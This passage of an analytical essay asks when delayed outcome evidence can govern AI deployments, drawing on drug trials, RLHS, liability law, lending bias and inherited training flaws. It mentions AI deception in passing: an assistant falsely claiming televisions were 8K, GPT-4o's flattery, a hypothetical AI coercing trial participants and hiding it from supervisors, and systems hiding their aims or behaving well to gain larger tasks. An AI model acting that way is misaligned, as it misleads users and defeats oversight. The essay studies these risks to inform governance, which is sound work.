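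The extra beats were a real sign of danger, but the drugs also had another effect on the heart that the extra beats did not reflect. In Prentice's terms, even among patients whose extra beats were under control, risk still depended on how that control had been achieved. The final analysis could not explain the mechanism. It also found that non-fatal problems, such as fainting and new rhythm disturbances, were equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched for these warning signs instead of trusting the heartbeat recordings would still have seen nothing wrong.

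A doctor treating individual patients would also have had little chance of noticing the harm. Some patients die of arrhythmia after a heart attack regardless of treatment, and a death on the drug looks the same. The harm became recognizable through comparison with the placebo group.

The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine. They enrolled sicker patients, who had more to gain, and allowed a higher dose. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early too, because too many patients on moricizine died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit had become unlikely.

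### Approve now, confirm later

Regulators sometimes act on an indicator because people also die while waiting for treatment. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves an indicator that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company may sell the drug at once but must run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or better.

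Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 (JAMA, 2024). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been taken off the label, and 7 (15%) were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. Confirmatory trials had shown improved survival or quality of life for only 20 (43%). The FDA had therefore granted regular approval to at least nine without that evidence, in many cases because another indicator had improved.

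Confirmation can take even longer when the treatment turns out not to work. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Eight years later, in 2019, a large trial found no benefit. The agency's own drug centre thought the evidence clear enough to propose withdrawing approval in 2020, but the FDA did not withdraw it until 2023, four years after the trial.

Accelerated approval is still defensible for a patient who will die before the confirmatory trial ends. It is tolerable because a useless or harmful drug hurts only the people who take it, and because the FDA can withdraw it from the market. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, so that the trial starts earlier. A regulator who applied accelerated approval to AI systems would need the harm to be limited to a system's users, the ability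 to withdraw the system, and a deadline for the confirming evidence.

### Where indicators usually work

The arrhythmia trial is famous partly because its outcome was so bad, and most early indicators don't mislead people this way. Online companies have far more experience with early indicators than medicine does. They test thousands of changes a year on random groups of users, usually for a few weeks, although they care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned from these tests.

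The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Simple indicators also worked well, and the experts often struggled to find a better one than the short-run version of the outcome itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is a partial exception. Its surrogate index closely matched the effect on revenue over 18 months, but choosing whom to target by their revenue in the first one to six months had no detectable benefit.

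This is good evidence that companies can manage ordinary product changes with early indicators. But two months is not very long, and 95% agreement means about ten wrong decisions in 200. A streaming service can tolerate that many because it can reverse bad changes to its home page.

The exceptions also follow a pattern, because in both cases the indicator measured activity or viewing time that people will give for a while to content that disappoints them. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the filters that pushed down clickbait. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, viewing time fell at first but rose above that of the comparison group within three months. Sigerson and colleagues add that simple indicators may do poorly for new products and radical changes, and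 conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

An AI system may be more likely to produce such exceptions than a web designer, because its training can optimize the indicator directly. If developers reward a model for users' immediate approval, it will learn to give whatever answers earn approval, including ones that users later regret. GPT-4o's flattery was an example.

### Simulated hindsight

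Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to keep the speed of immediate ratings without this fault. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. A rater who has just received advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the model can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues instead had a second model simulate what the user would do next and what would result, and showed the rater the simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

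They tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. The assistant saw a table with the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask it about the features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0. One whose purchase lacked the feature he needed scored −1, and one who got the feature scored up to 1, depending on how close he came to the lowest price for it. Training used 10,000 comparisons, and a larger language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator.

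When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose during training while the customers' true score fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models were 8K, though none were. After training with simulated hindsight, it said that none were.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
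|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why developers need something better than immediate ratings. The two assistants received almost equal ratings, yet people would on average have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first one's advice. The improvement also carried over to truthfulness tests that weren't part of the models' training.

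However, the researchers could always tell whether a simulated customer should be satisfied, because a table listed whether each television had 8K resolution. Hard tasks lack this advantage. If the assistant were choosing drugs, the researchers would need to know which drugs damage the liver to build the simulator, and that is what the hospital was waiting 90 days to find out.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even with an imperfect simulator. The simulator does not see what the assistant told the customer, so its errors do not depend on the assistant's words, and the assistant gains nothing by describing outcomes too favorably. This is a good answer to flattery, but training can still reward an assistant for exploiting simulator errors it did not cause. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts the effects of 99 out of 100 drugs but rates the remaining one, which is harmful,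 as the best of all. Training against this simulator will produce a system that prescribes the harmful drug to everybody.

Nobody can check the simulator's predictions in time, just as nobody could check the original system's choices, so the hospital has moved the unverified judgment without removing it. A forecasting model, such as the one Turtel and colleagues trained, has the same limit. Its record on questions about elections and company news is weak evidence of how well it can forecast a kind of event that has never happened.

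Moving the judgment can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to check. The hospital can test one simulator thoroughly on thousands of old cases with known outcomes and then use it for years. It can also use the simulator only to reject drugs that doctors or the system propose, rather than to choose among them. Then a drug the simulator overrates gets through only if a doctor or the system proposes it for some other reason. For a new drug, both precautions still depend on whether it is comparable to the drugs in the old cases.

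### What a near miss reveals

For rare disasters, the most natural early indicator is a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. The disaster rate is

*near misses and disasters together × share that become disasters*

Suppose a hospital's AI system orders a fatal overdose once in 10,000 cases, and the pharmacists catch 99 out of 100 of these orders. At 1,000 cases a day, the system makes such an error every ten days, but a patient dies only about once every 1,000 days. In its first year, the hospital would see about 36 near misses and have a 69% chance of no deaths. Near misses would usually give the hospital plenty of evidence about the system long before the first death.

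Near misses are much worse evidence of how often safeguards fail than of how often dangerous errors occur. Suppose a hospital cuts its pharmacists' hours, and they go from catching 99 of every 100 fatal orders to catching 90. Deaths rise tenfold, but reported near misses fall by 9%, so a manager who watches only near misses would think the hospital had become safer. To learn from a near miss, people have to find out what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

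How well near misses with AI systems predict disasters depends heavily on whether a safeguard or the system's own weakness prevented the disaster. If an agent fails to break into a bank because the bank's security is good, its successor may fail too. But a failure caused by a beginner's mistake shows that the agent was willing to break in and that a more capable model might succeed. A long run of such failures is not reassuring, since the share that become disasters may jump with the next release. A system that hides its aims until it can succeed would produce no near misses.

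### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability needs no early evidence because it relies on developers' fear of a late verdict. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) identifies the main obstacle, which is that defendants may cause more harm than they can pay for. A party with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

In his model, x is what the party spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, L is the loss and y is the party's assets. For society, the best level of care minimizes the first of these sums. Under strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes, a party that is indifferent to risk and has assets below L minimizes the second:

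*society: x + p(x) × L*

*the party: x + p(x) × y*

Suppose an AI company with assets of $1 billion can halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%, by taking a precaution that costs it $8 million. The precaution saves society $500 million on average but saves the company only $5 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. The company therefore won't take it, and would make the same decision if the disaster were a thousand times worse. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone, no one could make the company pay even the $1 billion.

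Shavell shows that the negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it took too little care, reduces the problem. The company could then escape all liability by taking the precaution, so it would spend $8 million to avoid an expected payment of $10 million. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows what proper care would have been, and for a new kind of AI system, nobody may know that.

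Governments can also require insurance. A company that had to insure against the full $100 billion would pay a premium of about $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so it would take the precaution or stay out of the business. Shavell warns that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can't, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because the company no longer risks even its own assets. The insurer must also be able to pay, and insurers have limited assets too.

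### Paying for the disaster at the near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that when a smaller harm reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should make the company responsible pay for that risk while it still can. The extra payment would be punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

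In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that the company can compensate. E_P is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity for all the harms that the company can compensate. A company would therefore pay most for injuries that share their causes with the catastrophe, and a near miss is informative for the same reason.

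The sums in the drug trial example are too small unless the near miss was certain to happen. If a system of this kind had only a 10% chance of causing a compensable harm first, the company would pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. Weil's formula corrects this if C_T is the harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million instead of $10 million. Each participant would then get $200 million, and the company would owe $20 billion. Many companies could not pay that, so Shavell's problem returns. Rarer near misses require larger awards, which are more likely to exceed the company's assets.

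Weil accepts, again in *The limits of liability* (2024), that his proposal fails where near misses are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face gives his view some support, since it was a serious failure that people survived and could trace to a company able to pay. But systems that would hide their aims might give no warning, and those are the systems it is most important to deter companies from releasing.

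Companies might also learn to remove the warnings while leaving the danger. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that liability could give them strong incentives to do this, but says the formula must give a lot of weight to elasticity. This is right in principle, but a jury would need to know how closely small failures and catastrophes are linked, which safety researchers cannot yet measure.

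Weil has a better reply to the complaint that juries can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Any policy against AI risk requires such an estimate, and a regulator who writes rules in advance has to make it before the system has failed. The jury's advantage from seeing the failure is limited, though, because Weil also wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at deployment. The failure can show the jury which dangers to examine, but it should not raise the jury's estimate of the probability.

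US law is a further barrier. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He argues that state courts could change this and that legislatures could do it faster. Even then, developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and many governments would be immune from liability for systems they run themselves.

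Fear of a penalty also restrains only companies that believe their system might fail. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe expects to pay nothing and takes no extra care. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with required coverage that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a company could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or had enough capital of its own. An insurer with no way to judge the system could guess at a premium, which would repeat the developer's mistake, or refuse to cover it. A refusal could prevent irreversible harm by stopping the system before anyone used it.

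## Which tasks late verdicts can cover

A late verdict covers a task if people can let the system act, wait for the outcome and correct the system then, without suffering a loss in the meantime that they would refuse to accept. Six questions help to decide whether a task meets this standard:

1. Is the loss from one decision bounded, at a level people could accept?
2. Is the total loss during the correction delay tolerable?
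3. Can someone restore what the decision damaged, or compensate for it?
4. Does correction take effect before the harm reaches its containment limit?
5. Will people observe the outcome and be able to attribute it to the decision?
6. Do failures occur independently across users and copies of the model?

The questions are put together from the arguments above. They are not an established standard, and nobody has checked them against a large set of real deployments.

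### Which failures are decisive

Late verdicts can't cover a task if they arrive after the containment limit, because even a correct verdict can no longer stop the harm. They also can't cover a task where one decision could cause an unacceptable loss, because the loss may happen before any verdict arrives. The operator can solve either problem only by changing the task before the system acts, for example by capping what one decision can do.

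Late verdicts can cover a task even when its errors cause irreparable harm, unless the harm is one people could not accept even once. A verdict on a fatal prescription, for example, can still protect later patients.

Operators can often fix the other failures. If the loss during the delay is too high, they can use the system for fewer decisions or shorten the delay. If nobody sees the outcomes, there will be no verdict until operators follow up cases or set up a comparison group.

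Dependence between failures can make the worst realistic case much worse. Suppose 10,000 decisions are pending and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the operator can expect about 100 of them and almost certainly fewer than 150. If a shared flaw means that either all the decisions are wrong or none are, the average is still 100, but there is a 1% chance of 10,000 errors. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they probably share many flaws. An operator who can't show that failures are independent should consider whether the loss would be acceptable if every pending decision were wrong.

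### Comparison with real-time failure detection

Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, lists three factors that determine how much automated monitoring an agent needs while it acts. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for tasks that affect someone's health and low for scheduling. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

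Stakes correspond roughly to the question about the loss from one decision, and reversibility to the question about repair. Affordances don't match any of the six questions exactly, but they affect several answers, because an agent with more tools can do more damage and its errors can cascade. None of the three factors covers when evidence arrives, whether anyone will see the outcome, or whether many copies fail together. This omission is reasonable in a guide to monitoring, because monitoring doesn't wait for outcomes.

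The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible and access to financial data as high-stakes, so an agent that makes small loans would need close monitoring. Late verdicts can still cover its lending decisions, because the lender can afford the bad loans. A system that only writes thirty-year economic plans has very limited affordances because it needs no tools, but late verdicts cover it poorly. Monitoring wouldn't help much either, since nobody could recognize a mistake in the plans at the time.

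### Eight kinds of task

The table gives typical answers, which the details of a deployment can change.

| Task | Loss from one decision bounded? | Loss during delay tolerable? | Repair possible? | Correction before containment limit? | Outcome seen and attributable? | Failures independent? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts nobody acts on | Yes | Yes | Nothing to repair | No growth | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes |
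| Small loans | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No growth | Only for approved loans | Partly | Yes, with some random approvals |
| Reversible code changes | Yes | Usually | Yes, from saved state | Usually | Usually | Partly | Yes, while the saved state is usable |
| Medical treatment advice | Yes | In small stages | Often not | Usually | With a comparison group | No | Borderline |
| Long-run policy advice | Sometimes | Rarely | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Mostly not |
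| Public disclosure of private data | Only with a cap | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Partly | No |
| Release of a self-spreading organism | No | No | No | Rarely | Perhaps | No | No |
| AI systems training their successors | No | No | Only from a sound earlier version | Unknown | Often not | No | No |

Late verdicts can cover a forecast only as long as nobody acts on it. If customers read that their bank will fail and withdraw their money, the forecast may cause the failure. The verdict would then be that the forecast was correct, although the bank might have survived without it. Manheim and Homewood think entertainment such as a text-based game may not need oversight, but they similarly warn that developers can too easily call an application harmless without considering its effects.

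### Loans and the outcomes of refusals

A lender loses at most about $500 on a bad $500 loan, and can plan for thousands of such loans. But an applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay nor default, so the lender receives verdicts only on its approvals. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general form, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

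Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues measured sampling bias at Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and employed some of the team (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024). Of 39,579 applicants whom the lender accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. The lender also approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of those did.

Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and the random sample had the same mix of applicants, the two rates imply that about 78% of the people it refused would have failed to repay on time. The other 22% would have repaid on time, but the lender would never have found out.

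The missing outcomes also make a scoring model look better than it is. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues had a lender repeatedly retrain its model on the applicants it had accepted. A test on previously accepted applicants suggested that only 1.4% of the loans the model approved would go bad. On a representative sample of all applicants, 21% did. Every verdict in the lender's records was correct, but they included almost none of the applicants the model was likely to get wrong.

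Statistical corrections help if acceptance depended only on information the lender recorded. In symbols, this condition is

*P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)*

where *a* is whether the lender accepted the applicant, *X* is the recorded information and *y* is whether the applicant would repay. A loan officer who turns people down because of an unrecorded impression breaks it. Even when it holds, the lender has to extrapolate to kinds of people it never accepts. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) recounts that when Crook and Banasik tested a correction of this kind in 2004, its assumption held only under narrow conditions.

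On Monedo's data, the best correction lowered the share of bad loans among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%. Evaluating the model with rough estimates of the refused applicants' risk helped more, cutting the typical error in estimating that share from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

Another partial remedy is to look at how refused applicants repay other debts, as *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does. More than 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one other loan product. Their repayment records are useful evidence, though a person who keeps up with a credit card may still fall behind on a mortgage.

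The simplest remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If 78% of them are bad risks, lending $500 each to 100 of them would lose at most about $39,000. A lender can afford that, although some of the borrowers will end up with debts they can't pay.

A lender can randomly approve some applicants it would normally reject, to learn whether they repay, because a wrong approval does limited harm. A company that sells made-to-order DNA also never learns which of the suspicious customers it refused were harmless, but it can't find out by sending some of them the DNA. Collecting missing outcomes this way is safe only if the loss from a single wrong decision is acceptable.

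### Code changes, treatments and policies

Late verdicts suit code changes well because developers can run the changed code to see what it does and go back to the earlier version if it fails. Manheim and Homewood point out that even a complex system's developers often don't understand what a change to its code will do, so watching an agent make the change isn't meaningful oversight.

Restoring the earlier state requires a saved copy, and someone has to confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action that counts as restorable only because of a saved copy returns to its stricter class if the save fails. A saved copy restores only the code, so the company still has to deal with any overcharges or leaked addresses. Running new code for 1% of customers first reduces both kinds of damage.

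Treatment advice is a borderline case for late verdicts. The harm from one decision usually stays with one patient but may be permanent, and hospitals that use the same model will share its mistakes. Suppose a flaw harms every patient with a certain kidney disease, who make up 1% of all patients. With the correction delay of 130 days and 20 patients a day at each hospital, the flaw would harm 260 people in ten hospitals and 26,000 in a thousand. Introducing the model in smaller stages therefore lets late verdicts cover much of this task, provided that the hospitals have a comparison group that lets them notice the harm.

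Capping the loss from each decision would help even more, for example by letting the system choose only among treatments that doctors already consider safe for the patient. A holding period is useful for planned surgery, when a second team has time to look for dangers, but is no use in an emergency. Antibiotics need stricter limits than most drugs because resistant infections can spread to people who never took them.

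Long-run policy advice is harder to cover. If a government asks an AI system how to reform pensions, the results may take thirty years to appear, and by then wars, recessions and other reforms will have affected them too. There will also be few verdicts, and even ten good outcomes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If many governments consult the same model, a single mistake may affect all of them.

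A government can make the advice easier to judge by trying the policy in ten randomly chosen districts and comparing them with the others. This limits the loss and helps show whether the policy caused the outcome, but it doesn't shorten the thirty-year wait. An expiry date on the law helps if the harm is slow and reversible. Neither measure helps with advice about whether to start a nuclear war.

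### Disclosures and organisms

Waghmare and Sufi always class a disclosure as irreversible, regardless of any saved copy or local exception, because nobody can take it back. Compensation depends on what leaked. If a customer's card number becomes public, the bank can issue a new card, but a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

Two changes reduce the danger without a late verdict. Limiting how many records an agent can read caps the size of any leak, and holding outgoing messages gives a person time to check them. The holding period works better here than for policy advice because people can usually recognize private data, although they may miss several harmless-looking facts that together identify a patient.

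Releasing a self-spreading organism fails on almost every question. One release can cause an unlimited series of infections or offspring that nobody can call back. Late evidence might show exactly who made the mistake, which would be useful in court, but it wouldn't stop the organism from spreading.

Smaller stages don't solve the problem when an organism can spread by itself, because releasing a thousandth as many organisms delays the harm by only about ten doublings. The people responsible need a barrier in place before the release, such as a sealed laboratory or a modification that stops the organism from reproducing. If the organism cannot reproduce, it will not spread by itself, and ordinary staged trials may become possible. They should also have strong evidence before the release that the barrier works, because a late verdict on the barrier has the same problem as a late verdict on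 the release.

### Errors that successors inherit

AI systems do not yet train their successors on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this is avoidable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A system that trained its successor might choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. Those choices would affect everything the successor did, so the loss from one bad choice has no obvious limit. The successor could also pass an error on to its own successor before anyone found it.

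OpenAI has had a harmless case of an inherited error, even though people ran the training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for a "Nerdy" conversational style had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Further training then spread the habit to other styles.

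OpenAI dropped the style in March and removed the faulty reward. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblin habit immediately when they tested the new model on programming, and added an instruction to suppress it. A tendency to give slightly worse advice about safety research would be much harder to notice than an unexpected goblin.

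Inspecting the training data may not reveal such a tendency. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated texts. A second model trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often. The second model picked up the preference even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

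A model can also pass on a preference without writing any text for its successor. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge that favoured one animal scored their output. In 17 of 48 versions, the student's preference measurably moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, for example a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. But when the judges instead favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers.

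There is also evidence that hidden inheritance is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied student models trained on numbers generated by a model with a favourite animal. The preference passed on only under some settings of LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. In one test, the student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

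Nief and colleagues give good reason not to assume that every flaw will pass to a successor invisibly. But their experiments used imitation of number sequences, so they don't show whether a judge's scores or ordinary paraphrases can transmit a flaw, and a dataset that looks clean is still weak evidence that the successor is sound.

How much inheritance matters depends on how often a flaw survives from one generation to the next. Suppose a developer starts training a new model every seven weeks and a verdict on a flaw takes a year. Seven successors will have begun training by then. If a flawed model passes the flaw to its successor half the time, the chance that the flaw survives to the seventh successor is less than 1%. If it passes on the flaw 95% of the time, the chance is 70%.

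New flaws can also arise along the way. Let *p* be the chance that a flawed model has a flawed successor, and *u* the chance that a sound model has one. If nobody intervenes, the share of flawed models eventually settles at

*u / (1 − p + u)*

With *u* at 1%, the formula gives about 2% when *p* is 50% and 17% when *p* is 95%. If flaws never disappear, every model eventually has one. The formula leaves out a lot, but it shows how misalignment could become more frequent and less understood, as Anthropic warns in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

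With a holding period and saved state, late verdicts can cover part of this task. The developer doesn't use a new model to train the next one until enough verdicts have arrived, and keeps the last version that people have good reason to trust. If a flaw appears, the developer goes back to that version. This covers only flaws that appear during the wait and do tolerable harm in the meantime. Judges from a different model family may also help, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer from such judges, but their experiments were too small to rule it out.

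### Whether the test needs the judgment people lack

Someone who can't evaluate a system's answers may also be unable to judge how much harm they could do. There is evidence for this objection even with software tools, which are much easier to classify than policies. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 tools with the classes implied by the hints that come with the tools. The two classifications differed for 118 tools. For 20 of these, the hints would have let the tool act without approval where Waghmare and Sufi's labels required it. Either set of labels could be wrong, so the comparison shows only that classification is uncertain.

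A conservative default reduces the judgment required. Waghmare and Sufi put every unrecognized action in the strictest class, and an operator needs a specific reason to move it to a milder one. The absence of an obviously dangerous word is not a good enough reason. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it may call a function that changes something.

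Under this default, answering "we don't know" to any of the six questions counts as "no". This will hold back some harmless systems, and in medicine patients may miss a better treatment as a result. The default also lets people who may want to sell the system decide what counts as an exception, so somebody else should approve exceptions.

Limits on the environment require even less judgment. If a lending system can't pay out more than $500, the lender knows the most it can lose on one loan without knowing whether the loan is wise. Manheim and Homewood mention similar limits on two kinds of machine that people also watch. Infusion pumps have fixed ranges for dose and flow, and industrial robots work inside cages.

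Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, objects that constraints alone assume people can predict failures, while monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. This is a strong objection to a list of forbidden actions, which covers only what its writer thought of. It is weaker against a payment limit, which caps the loss whatever led the system to make a bad loan. But the limit covers only payments, so if the lending system can also send emails, it may still reveal applicants' incomes.

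Advice is the hardest thing to limit in this way, because the harm depends on what people do with it. A government can restrict how much of a recommendation it carries out, but it needs some idea of what could go wrong to choose a sensible restriction. The objection is therefore largely right for long-run policy advice, where the conservative default is the only part of the answer that still applies.

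### Whether a good record carries over

A system's good record can fail to carry over even within the same task when the inputs change, as the difference between 1.4% and 21% bad loans in the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues shows. A company will still be tempted to trust a system with uncovered tasks because it has performed well on covered ones.

A change of use can also remove a safeguard that the safety record depended on. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on an occupant to take over in heavy rain, which doesn't work if the passengers are children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs someone to notice it, which may not happen if it carries only parcels. Years of safe driving with adults inside would not reveal either problem.

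A simple calculation shows how much unfamiliar cases matter. Suppose a system has *n* clean verdicts, and a share *s* of the cases in its new task are unlike any in the record. By the rule of three, and with no other evidence about the unfamiliar cases, a cautious operator should allow for a failure rate of

*(1 − s) × 3/n + s*

With 100,000 clean verdicts, the rule of three alone puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.003%. If 2% of the new cases are unfamiliar, the limit rises to about 2%, and another million clean verdicts on the old task would barely lower it. This worst case assumes the system fails on every unfamiliar case. It may handle them well, but the old verdicts can't show whether it does.

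The calculation also assumes that the familiar cases stay the same, but higher stakes can change them by attracting people who want to exploit the system. An assistant that approves $50 refunds may have an excellent record because few criminals study it. If the shop lets it approve $50,000 payments, criminals have a good reason to study it. A system might also behave well on small tasks in order to be given larger ones.

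A system's track record is the best guide to new work when the operator changes only the number of cases. A lender that expands into a neighbouring town, for example, can compare the new applicants with the old ones, start with small loans and wait for the repayments. A bad record is relevant to a wider range of tasks than a good one. A system that invents precedents in disputes over parking fines should not be used to draft a constitution, but a thousand sound answers about parking fines would not be enough to qualify it for that task.
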